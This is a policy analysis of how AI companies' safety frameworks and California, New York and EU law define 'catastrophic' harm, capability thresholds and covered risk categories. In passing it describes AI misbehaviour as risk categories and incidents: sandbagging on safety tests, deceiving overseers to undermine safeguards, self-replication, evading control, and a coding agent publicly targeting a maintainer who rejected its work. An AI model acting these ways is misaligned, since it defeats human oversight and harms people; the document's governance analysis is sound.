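# Which harms should trigger stronger safeguards: the scope of "catastrophic" harm in AI labs' safety frameworks

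## What is a capability threshold, and what happens when a model crosses one?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company says which dangerous abilities in a model would lead it to add stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards would be. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other developers of large general-purpose models have one. Most frameworks cover only the most serious harms a model could contribute to, such as attacks with mass-casualty weapons. They rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them.

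METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. Lawmakers also took up the idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act to these company policies.

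### From threat model to safeguards

In a safety framework, a company promises to add certain protections if a model can do certain things. Anthropic (2026) explains that it chose conditional promises because, in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces and the risks that worried the company did not exist yet. This approach let it commit to protections in advance without adding them before its models needed them.

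A capability threshold starts with a threat model, which is a stated account of who could use a model to cause which harm, and by what steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, describes two ways to build a threat model in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts can start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and ask where a model could help the attacker. Or they can start from what models can do and ask who might misuse it. Google DeepMind then looks for the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of these paths to end in severe harm. It uses that set as the threshold and calls it a Critical Capability Level.

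Capability thresholds can be fairly specific. One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and use them.

Evaluations test whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In some, testers compare the model's answers to a set of questions with those of experts. In others, people attempt a task with and without the model. Anthropic at first fixed its tests in advance, but such tests could miss new dangers or give warnings too early. In October 2024, it replaced this approach with a requirement for an affirmative argument that a model was still far enough from the threshold.

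A crossed threshold calls for heightened safeguards. Anthropic's current set, AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, came into use in May 2025. In the design that Anthropic described beforehand, the protection against misuse had four layers:

- access controls, which allow looser settings for vetted users
- classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers as they appear and block those on a defined list of topics
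- slower and more thorough monitoring of conversations afterwards
- rapid repair when someone finds a way around the safeguards

The safeguards also include tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. Under version 2 of its framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, a model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while still in development.

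A company can still release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum calls the standard for this second judgement the "acceptable deployment threshold".

### Capability, severity and risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to use that ability for harm or how many people would suffer. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast it with a risk threshold, which limits the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. In their example, a risk threshold might require that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage rise by no more than Y percentage points. Older industries routinely set such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing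 should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

The X in that example is a severity threshold: the least harm, in deaths, injuries or money, that a framework or law counts as catastrophic. A severity threshold helps determine which harms a framework covers. The capability threshold then sets the point at which safeguards against one of those harms must start.

Regulators also use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations in a class with extra duties. Koessler and colleagues would use this measure only as a first filter, because computation is a rough proxy for capability, and capability is an imperfect proxy for risk.

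In principle, then, a risk threshold is the better trigger. Companies mostly rely on capability thresholds because nobody can yet estimate the risks with much confidence. There are few past incidents to learn from, and while companies know their models, governments know more about how many people might misuse the models and how skilled those people are. Testing what a model can do involves much less uncertainty. A company that had to keep its estimated risk below a set level would also have a motive to underestimate it.

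Capability thresholds are convenient, but Koessler and colleagues point out that companies which set them without estimating risk may accept far more danger in one field than in another without noticing. In 2024 the companies also seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, for instance where society already has good defences. Koessler and colleagues propose choosing a risk threshold first, mapping the routes from capability to harm, and working out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. The capability threshold would still trigger the safeguards, but its level would be based on an estimate of risk.

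How strict a limit should be also depends on how many harms it covers. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the old total of 90. By the same reasoning, a risk threshold that covers only a few scenarios should be stricter than one that covers many, because those few account for less of the total risk.

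### Uplift, and the baseline it depends on

Thresholds for misuse are based on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The size of the uplift depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose 20 of 100 novices can finish a task with a search engine, and 35 can with a new model. The uplift over the search engine is 15 percentage points. If 33 can already finish the task with a free rival model, the uplift over that model is two percentage points.

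The companies chose quite different baselines in the frameworks that METR and the Frontier Model Forum surveyed in 2025:

| Company | What it compared a model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 (High threshold for biological and chemical threats) |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI (threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) |
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline, for the assessment before safeguards |
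| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including models that anyone can download |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other leading models |
| Amazon | Other publicly available research and existing tools |

A fixed baseline can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when rivals take fewer precautions. A moving baseline avoids that problem but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, if ten companies have the same limit on added risk and each releases a model that adds a tenth of that amount, none reaches its own limit, but together they add the full amount.

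The terms absolute and marginal risk reflect the same choice. Absolute risk is all the danger that remains after a company has applied its safeguards, while marginal risk is the danger that a particular model adds to what would exist anyway. Koessler and colleagues prefer the marginal measure for harms that AI only makes worse, such as cyberattacks, as long as the increase is given as a number of cases rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. They also warn that if each company counts its rivals' expected models as part of the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

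In its current policy, Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk already posed by other developers' models. If an argument about this added, or marginal, risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report containing the argument.

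### What protects against everything else

Every model also gets baseline safeguards, whatever its abilities: training to refuse harmful requests, a usage policy that binds customers, and action against accounts that break it. These safeguards cover harms far less severe than those that capability thresholds address. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that Anthropic revised its usage policy in October 2026 to ban sustained and pointless cruelty toward its own models from 12 November. The article also mentions a Florida woman who faces a felony charge over written threats after Anthropic passed her chat messages to the police.

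Leaving a harm out of the framework does not mean the company permits it. Anthropic states in its policy that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and it leaves those to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. But the framework does not commit the company to test whether a new model makes those harms easier to cause, or to apply stricter safeguards if it does. It also does not require the company to publish its reasoning about them. For harms inside the framework, that reasoning can be long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, spends more than sixty pages on a single threat model, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings.

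Heron is an invented model whose developer has a threshold for known biological weapons much like Anthropic's. The threat model is a small group of people with ordinary science degrees. In the first test, Heron answers written biology questions better than most experts, but this doesn't show whether it would help people succeed in a laboratory. So the company pays for a trial in which two groups of novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, one with internet search alone and the other with Heron as well. The group with Heron finishes more of the tasks, but the gap is modest and the groups are small. The threshold refers to "significant" help without giving a number. The company cannot rule out that Heron's help is significant, so it decides to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

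Now that Heron has crossed the threshold, the company applies the stronger safeguards it committed to. Engineers put classifiers on Heron's biology conversations, and vaccine researchers whose work the classifiers would block can apply for vetted access. The security team reduces the number of people who can access the model's weights. Outside testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards for most questions in the field. They find a weakness, and the company fixes it. Once the company judges the remaining risk acceptable, it releases Heron with a report on the tests.

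In the same weeks, an employee notices that Heron writes far more convincing scam emails than its predecessor. The framework has no threshold for fraud. Heron's refusal training still applies, and the company closes the accounts of fraudsters it catches. The company may choose to do more, but the framework does not require it to measure how much Heron helps scammers, build a classifier for scams or delay the release.

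### Unclear crossings and changing promises

Heron's ambiguous trial resembles what happened at Anthropic. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, especially because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

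Even a more exactly worded threshold can leave doubt about whether a model has crossed it. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, that the company can plausibly attribute to automation. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain (three times the computation, used three times as efficiently), so a year at double pace would bring an 81-fold gain, as much as two normal years. METR, an outside reviewer, had access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

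Five days after that review, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had issued a document stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true. Because the threshold's wording covers expected progress, a company can cross it before any of its released models does.

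Anthropic has also changed what it must do when a model crosses a threshold. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3, of February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, the plan and the recommendation are nearly the same, and Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard by keeping ASL-3 or stronger safeguards. They differ more for automated research, where Anthropic recommends protection that would hold even against attackers backed by leading states. Its own plan includes ambitious security research and full records of its AI development, but does not guarantee that it will reach that standard.

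Anthropic defends the split as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious, but the split leaves a threshold with less force than before. In version 3.4, the company still promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors in highly capable models, for as long as it cannot make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It makes the same promise if all the relevant competitors can make such a case and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

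## How large must a harm be to count as catastrophic?

The reach of a safety framework depends on what a company or lawmaker means by "catastrophic." OpenAI's policy sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Lawmakers in California and New York set it at more than 50, and Anthropic's policy has no general number. These severity thresholds matter mostly before any harm occurs, because a company has no reason to set capability thresholds for a field in which it sees no plausible route to damage on that scale.

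### The companies' own definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, covered any risk that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". This included existential risk. OpenAI did not specify how many people counted as "many individuals", so the threshold could be 40 or 40,000.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April, also specified a scale for deaths and injuries. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or an economic loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures also address many lesser harms. A field gets capability thresholds only if, among other conditions,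 a model could plausibly contribute to harm this severe.

The worst cases OpenAI considers are far larger than this minimum. OpenAI (2023) explained its top risk level for biological weapons by citing the possibility of millions of deaths, roughly a thousand times the minimum that version 2 later set.

Anthropic took another approach in version 3.4 of its policy (July 2026). It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. The term broadly means the risk of the gravest harms that advanced AI could cause, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy is more concrete about novel chemical and biological weapons, which count if they could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", a pandemic that killed millions. Known weapons need only have "serious potential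 for catastrophic damages", a criterion that depends on the general definition.

### The definitions in law

The State of California's SB 53 (2025), signed on 29 September and in force since January 2026, has exact figures. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

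- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Intangible property counts towards the billion-dollar threshold, but a fall in share value does not. Lawmakers also excluded risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity.

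New York's RAISE Act originally defined severe harm differently from California's law. In the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, a "critical harm" meant death or serious injury for 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). The bill also required a closer link between developer and harm. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, while California's law uses the word "contribute", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats California's definition almost word for word, with the same kinds of conduct and exclusions.

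California also changed its threshold while drafting SB 53. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described catastrophic risks under the bill as those that would result in more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the death threshold to 50 and kept the $1 billion figure.

Both states also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", some of which involve much less harm. A developer must file a report if one person suffers bodily injury because the developer lost control of a model or because someone stole the model's weights. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York.

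The European Union has no casualty figure for what it calls systemic risk, so companies have to judge severity themselves. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act names four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A company that follows the Code identifies and analyses the risks in those areas, then decides whether they are acceptable. METR (2025) published an example of the document such a company might write, organised around these steps.

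### Why companies keep two documents

A company that sells its models in California and Europe has to satisfy definitions that differ from its own. OpenAI uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to set out how it meets SB 53 and the EU Code. Its *Preparedness Framework* still describes the company's own approach, including where it goes beyond the law. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

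OpenAI's legal document covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in one incident. Because the document introduces these figures with the word "including", they are examples rather than a strict minimum. They leave out serious injuries, which SB 53 counts, although OpenAI adopts the statute's definition of catastrophic risk elsewhere in the document.

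Even on the lowest reading of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions", the voluntary bar is 40 times higher than the legal one in deaths and 200 times higher in money. Yet the lower legal bar does not bring in safeguards earlier for biology and chemistry. The second of three risk tiers in OpenAI's legal document describes a model that, compared with the tools of 2021, gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The High threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* has almost the same wording. The third tier likewise matches the Critical threshold, and the cyber tiers are close to their counterparts. OpenAI could use a far smaller number for severity without changing the level of ability that triggers the safeguards.

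Anthropic made the same split in December 2025, when it became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic presents its Frontier Compliance Framework as covering its legal duties and its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. In the latter, Anthropic says it wants to concentrate on its most central measures rather than cover every obligation.

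SB 53 gives companies another reason to keep the documents apart, whether or not it influenced them. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer must also publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification. If a company had only one document, these rules would apply to every ambitious promise in it. A separate compliance document limits that exposure, but a state may then be unable to enforce the stricter promises.

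In its June 2026 proposals for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommends that legislation define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, though it declines to use that definition in its own policy. The two positions are compatible, since a law that carries penalties needs a clearer boundary than a voluntary plan. But anyone who reads that an Anthropic model poses little catastrophic risk has to find out which definition the company is using.

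### Four harms under each definition

The differences are easier to see with the same cases run through every definition. Suppose that an AI model gave substantial help in each of these:

- Attackers release a toxic chemical in a railway station and kill 60 people.
- A cyberattack costs businesses $3 billion and kills no one.
- Someone deliberately starts an epidemic, which kills 5,000 people.
- Over a year, 60 people in different places die of drug overdoses after separate conversations with the model.

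| Definition | Chemical release | Cyberattack | Epidemic | Overdoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Unclear: are 60 people "many"? | No | Yes | Unclear: are 60 people "many"? |
| OpenAI, version 2, 2025 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | Probably not | Probably not | The company decides | Almost certainly not |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Yes, if the model gave expert-level weapons help | Only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight or evaded control | Yes, if the model gave expert-level weapons help | No |
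| OpenAI, legal document | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU systemic risk | In a listed area, no minimum toll | In a listed area, no minimum toll | In a listed area, no minimum toll | Outside the four areas |

The chemical release shows how much the voluntary and legal definitions differ. Its 60 deaths exceed the legal figure by ten but are far below OpenAI's "thousands". The cause also matters. If the 60 people had died in an accident at a chemical plant whose staff had asked a model about maintenance, no weapon would have been involved, and SB 53 would not cover the case unless the model had evaded control or acted criminally on its own.

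These definitions concern potential harm, so an actual death toll is only a guide. A model that helps attackers kill 60 people in a station might help better-prepared attackers kill thousands. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that such a model had crossed its threshold for known chemical weapons, even though the station attack would hardly meet its definition of a catastrophe.

The cyberattack causes $3 billion of damage, three times the minimum in SB 53, but whether it qualifies also depends on human supervision. If a criminal gang supervised the model throughout, the attack does not qualify. If the gang gave the model a target and left it to work alone, it probably does. SB 53 also disregards falls in the victims' share prices, so if these made up $2.5 billion of the total, only $500 million would count, half the required amount. The figure in OpenAI's legal document covers "losses"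 more broadly and has no condition about human oversight.

Five thousand deaths are enough to meet every definition that sets a number. It is less clear whether they meet Anthropic's wording, since an epidemic of this size is far smaller than COVID-19 and might not destabilise any global system. The deaths are fairly easy to treat as a "single incident" because they all trace back to one release, even though they occur over months and perhaps in several countries. If the same group had released the pathogen in four cities over a year, a court might have to decide whether that was one incident or four, because SB 53 does not define the phrase.

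The overdoses kill as many people as the chemical release, but they don't meet SB 53's "single incident" requirement because the law treats them as 60 incidents with one death each. Even without those words, the law would not cover them, because advice about drugs is not among the kinds of conduct it lists. If the 60 people had instead died at one festival, from one contaminated batch made with a model's help, that would be a single incident with more than 50 deaths, and it would match the figures in OpenAI's legal document. SB 53 would still not cover it unless the drug counted as a chemical weapon.

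The requirement that a model "materially contribute" to the harm also narrows the definitions. If the group behind the chemical release included a trained chemist and used the model only to translate an email to a supplier, the model's contribution was hardly material, but it clearly was material if the model solved a step the group was stuck on. The statute sets no threshold between these cases. The phrase is still broader than the original New York test, because a model can contribute materially to an attack that was never a probable consequence of releasing it. Material contribution is harder to judge for the overdoses, since some of the 60 people might have taken the same dose without the model's advice.

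### Ten real incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how criteria of this kind work by applying them step by step to ten documented incidents. They built their own set of eight criteria from AI regulation and from reporting rules in fields such as public health, finance and aviation, rather than applying SB 53 or the EU AI Act directly. They classified each incident as "escalate" if it needed international coordination, "alert" if it called for shared information or support, and "discard" otherwise.

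Five of the ten incidents escalated. In one, a group linked to China used Anthropic's coding tool for an espionage campaign against critical infrastructure in several countries. In another, people used xAI's Grok to mass-produce sexualised images of real people, including minors. The other three were psychological harm among chatbot users and two Russian influence operations. The two cases that produced alerts were an exposed database on a platform for AI agents and a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

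The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in India, military targeting in Gaza, and a school shooting. In the ricin case, the authorities had not confirmed that AI played any part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Before the shooting, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with the attacker, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. The researchers excluded the shooting because the criteria cover harm that AI helped cause, and in this case AI might have given a warning. They excluded the Gaza case because many AI rules do not cover military uses.

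The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role. They worked less well for the Grok images and the psychological harm, because each image or conversation looked minor on its own, even though Grok produced about 6,700 of these images an hour at its peak. Both cases were escalated only because Gomez and colleagues had included a rule for grouping incidents with a common cause. SB 53 has no such rule, and the EU AI Act refers to risks that spread at scale but gives no method for finding a pattern across incidents. How far small harms should be added together is a separate dispute, but the study shows that a test based on single events can miss very large numbers of small harms.

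Gomez and colleagues report that both cases passed the severity test once they had grouped the incidents, even though neither case reached the required level in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored one level lower in several categories, and the scale had no way to add these scores up. It is hard to see how the cases passed unless the assessors relied partly on their own judgement.

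The study also criticises rules that wait for confirmed harm. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of its model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The developer will see the theft but may never learn what the thieves did with the model. The World Health Organization handles a comparable problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would require developers to report stolen weights even without death or injury.

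EU reporting rules for "serious incidents" set a much lower threshold than SB 53, because serious harm to one person's health can be enough. Some of the 60 overdoses might therefore each count as a serious incident, but only after the harm had happened. Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measurable standard for "serious" harm to health. They see the opposite problem in California's fixed thresholds. A data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would meet neither the casualty threshold nor the billion-dollar one.

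Ten incidents are a small sample, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. Escalation in the study also differs from catastrophe as the statutes define it. The espionage campaign escalated at once, but its published description mentions no mass casualties or billion-dollar loss, so it would probably not meet SB 53's definition. The study is better evidence of which kinds of harm are hard to capture under these rules than of how many incidents a regulator would miss.

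### Numbers against plain words

A numerical threshold lets outsiders check a company's claim about whether a harm was catastrophic. If 60 people die in an attack, the company cannot argue that the toll was below the legal threshold, though it could still dispute other matters, such as how much its model contributed. Under Anthropic's wording, the company could classify an epidemic with 5,000 deaths as catastrophic or not, and no outsider could show that it had misapplied its policy.

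But the numbers look arbitrary near the threshold. SB 53 covers an attack with 51 casualties but not one with 50, although the difference is unimportant. The statute also gives a serious injury the same weight as a death. Its two thresholds equate one casualty with about $20 million of property damage, compared with about $100 million on the lowest reading of OpenAI's version 2. Neither OpenAI nor the lawmakers present these as values of a life, and the change from 100 casualties to 50 in a single summer suggests that the legal threshold is a convention. That threshold may also last a long time, because the annual review that SB 53 requires from January 2027 covers the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" but not "catastrophic risk".

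Numerical thresholds are also harder to apply before an attack than after one, when deaths can be counted. A company deciding on safeguards has to judge whether a risk of more than 50 deaths is "foreseeable and material", and careful analysts can disagree about that. SB 53 leaves the company to choose the capability thresholds that would signal such a risk. OpenAI's two documents use nearly identical capability thresholds even though their severity figures differ by a factor of at least 40, which illustrates how loosely the thresholds are tied to severity.

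Numerical thresholds do affect which scenarios a company must take seriously. If the minimum is 50 casualties, the company has to consider chemical attacks on a single building, whereas a minimum of thousands lets it concentrate on epidemics and set aside many chemical attacks. A definition without a number allows either choice, so critics cannot point to a threshold that the company has ignored. But such a definition works better for harms that are hard to count, such as a lasting breakdown of international order, which a casualty figure would not capture.

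European financial rules offer a middle way. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, firms assess computer failures on several measures, including whether they affect more than 100,000 clients, cause more than 24 hours of disruption or cost more than €100,000. Firms count related failures together if they have the same cause. These thresholds are also conventions, but a failure that falls below one can still exceed another.

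A company could combine the two approaches more simply by setting a numerical threshold and describing in plain words the serious harms that the threshold does not cover. OpenAI's legal document comes close, because its figures are examples within a broader definition. Anthropic could do the same in its voluntary policy. It could still use its judgement in unusual cases, but it would have to explain why it left out any harm that exceeded the threshold.

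## Which kinds of harm do the frameworks cover, and how were they chosen?

Most safety frameworks cover weapons that could kill large numbers of people, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control. Google DeepMind also covers manipulation and Meta covers mass fraud, while Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI and Meta have published their criteria for choosing which harms to cover. These include how bad a harm would be, how well the company can measure it, and whether anyone could repair the damage.

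### The current lists

The newest lists include those in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The entries for xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere come from METR's December 2025 survey, and some of those companies may have revised their policies since. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

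| Framework | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research and control | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | No threshold | Automated AI research; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | None |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological only as a research topic | Yes | AI self-improvement; four related abilities as research topics | None |
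| OpenAI, legal document, May 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research and misalignment | Harmful manipulation |
| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological | Yes | Loss of control | Mass fraud, extortion and scams |
| xAI | CBRN | Yes | Loss of control | None named |
| Microsoft | CBRN | Yes | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | None |
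| Amazon | CBRN | Yes | Automated AI research | None |
| NVIDIA | CBRN | Yes | None named | Manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | None named | Malware; insecure code | None named | Child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination |

The weapons thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cover only chemical and biological weapons. According to METR's summary, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy (2.2) covered all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, as well as cyber operations.

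OpenAI's own framework has two lists. The company tests each major new model for its three Tracked Categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and prepares safeguards for them in advance. The five Research Categories commit it to less. For these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to publish summaries where feasible. They are:

- nuclear and radiological weapons
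- autonomous replication, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources
- long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a cyberattack over many steps without human direction
- sandbagging, in which a model does worse on safety tests than it would in real use
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model

Sandbagging and undermining safeguards may not injure anyone directly, but they could make the tests and protections for the Tracked Categories unreliable.

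Google DeepMind has expanded its list to include less severe harms as well as new kinds of harm. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) refined its Critical Capability Levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Seven months later it added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover "significant" rather than "severe" harm and call for a proportionate response. So far there are two, one for CBRN weapons and one for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that they might undermine human control. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no Tracked Capability Level. Version 3.1 was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July.

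The lower level could extend the framework to less catastrophic weapons attacks, but nobody outside the company can tell how many. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer from the GovAI team welcomes the new levels and notes that the two CBRN thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". Google DeepMind has not explained how it distinguishes the two. The reviewer also thinks the company could better justify its choice of levels.

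Meta is the only company in the table that names mass fraud as a harm of its own. Under cybersecurity, it covers large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from automated fraud, extortion and scams. In its scenario, AI finds victims, writes messages to them, gains their trust over time and moves the money, at far lower cost than would otherwise be possible.

Meta added loss of control in version 2 of its framework. It defines this risk by two failures, rather than by who would be harmed: losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Meta does not try to list the resulting harms, because many "may not be reasonably foreseeable", but it assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow.

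Other companies make a similar exception for automated AI research, which is not a harm in itself. Google DeepMind includes it because such research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. OpenAI gives a related reason, that capabilities might grow too fast for its oversight to keep up. So the lists include both disasters a company wants to prevent and conditions that might leave it unable to prevent them.

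Of the frameworks, NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover the most ordinary harms, such as unlawful discrimination. METR notes that both emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophe. Neither company is among the nine that METR credits with capability thresholds, so their wider lists do not show that a company could attach the same heavy safeguards to a much broader set of harms.

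### Five tests for a harm

OpenAI introduced its tests for selecting Tracked Categories in April 2025 and says Meta's first framework informed them. Each category has to involve a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's current framework has four tests with nearly the same wording, but no separate one for measurability.

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. Meta also wants at least one scenario along that pathway that it can simulate. Autonomous replication seems to have failed OpenAI's plausibility test. OpenAI does not say which test each Research Category failed, but it explains that the threat models for replication and long-range autonomy are not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive. Requiring a pathway keeps pure speculation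 off the list, but it can also exclude a real danger because too few people have studied it to identify one.

In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to its Research Categories, partly because the risk is hard to measure. A nuclear attack could easily meet the company's severity test, but OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary information is classified. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which make an attack less likely rather than harder to measure. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building nuclear weapons and checks that they do so.

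The severity test excludes harms such as discriminatory hiring. If a model unlawfully rejected thousands of job applicants, the harm would be widespread but would fall far short of OpenAI's figures for deaths, injuries and economic loss. Meta's equivalent test has no figures and instead requires "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects. This leaves more room for judgement, which may be part of the reason mass fraud is on Meta's list.

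An outcome meets OpenAI's "net new" test if existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce it at the same scale, for the same cost or in the hands of the same people. A nerve agent that a novice produced using a model would meet the test, but one that a state weapons programme had made for decades normally would not, since the programme could produce it without the model.

The result therefore depends heavily on how a company describes the harm. Described simply as investment fraud, the harm is centuries old and not net new. A fraud operation in which AI runs tens of thousands of convincing accounts with hardly any staff is new in scale and cost. Meta describes fraud in this more specific way, but a company that used the general description could apply the same test and leave fraud out.

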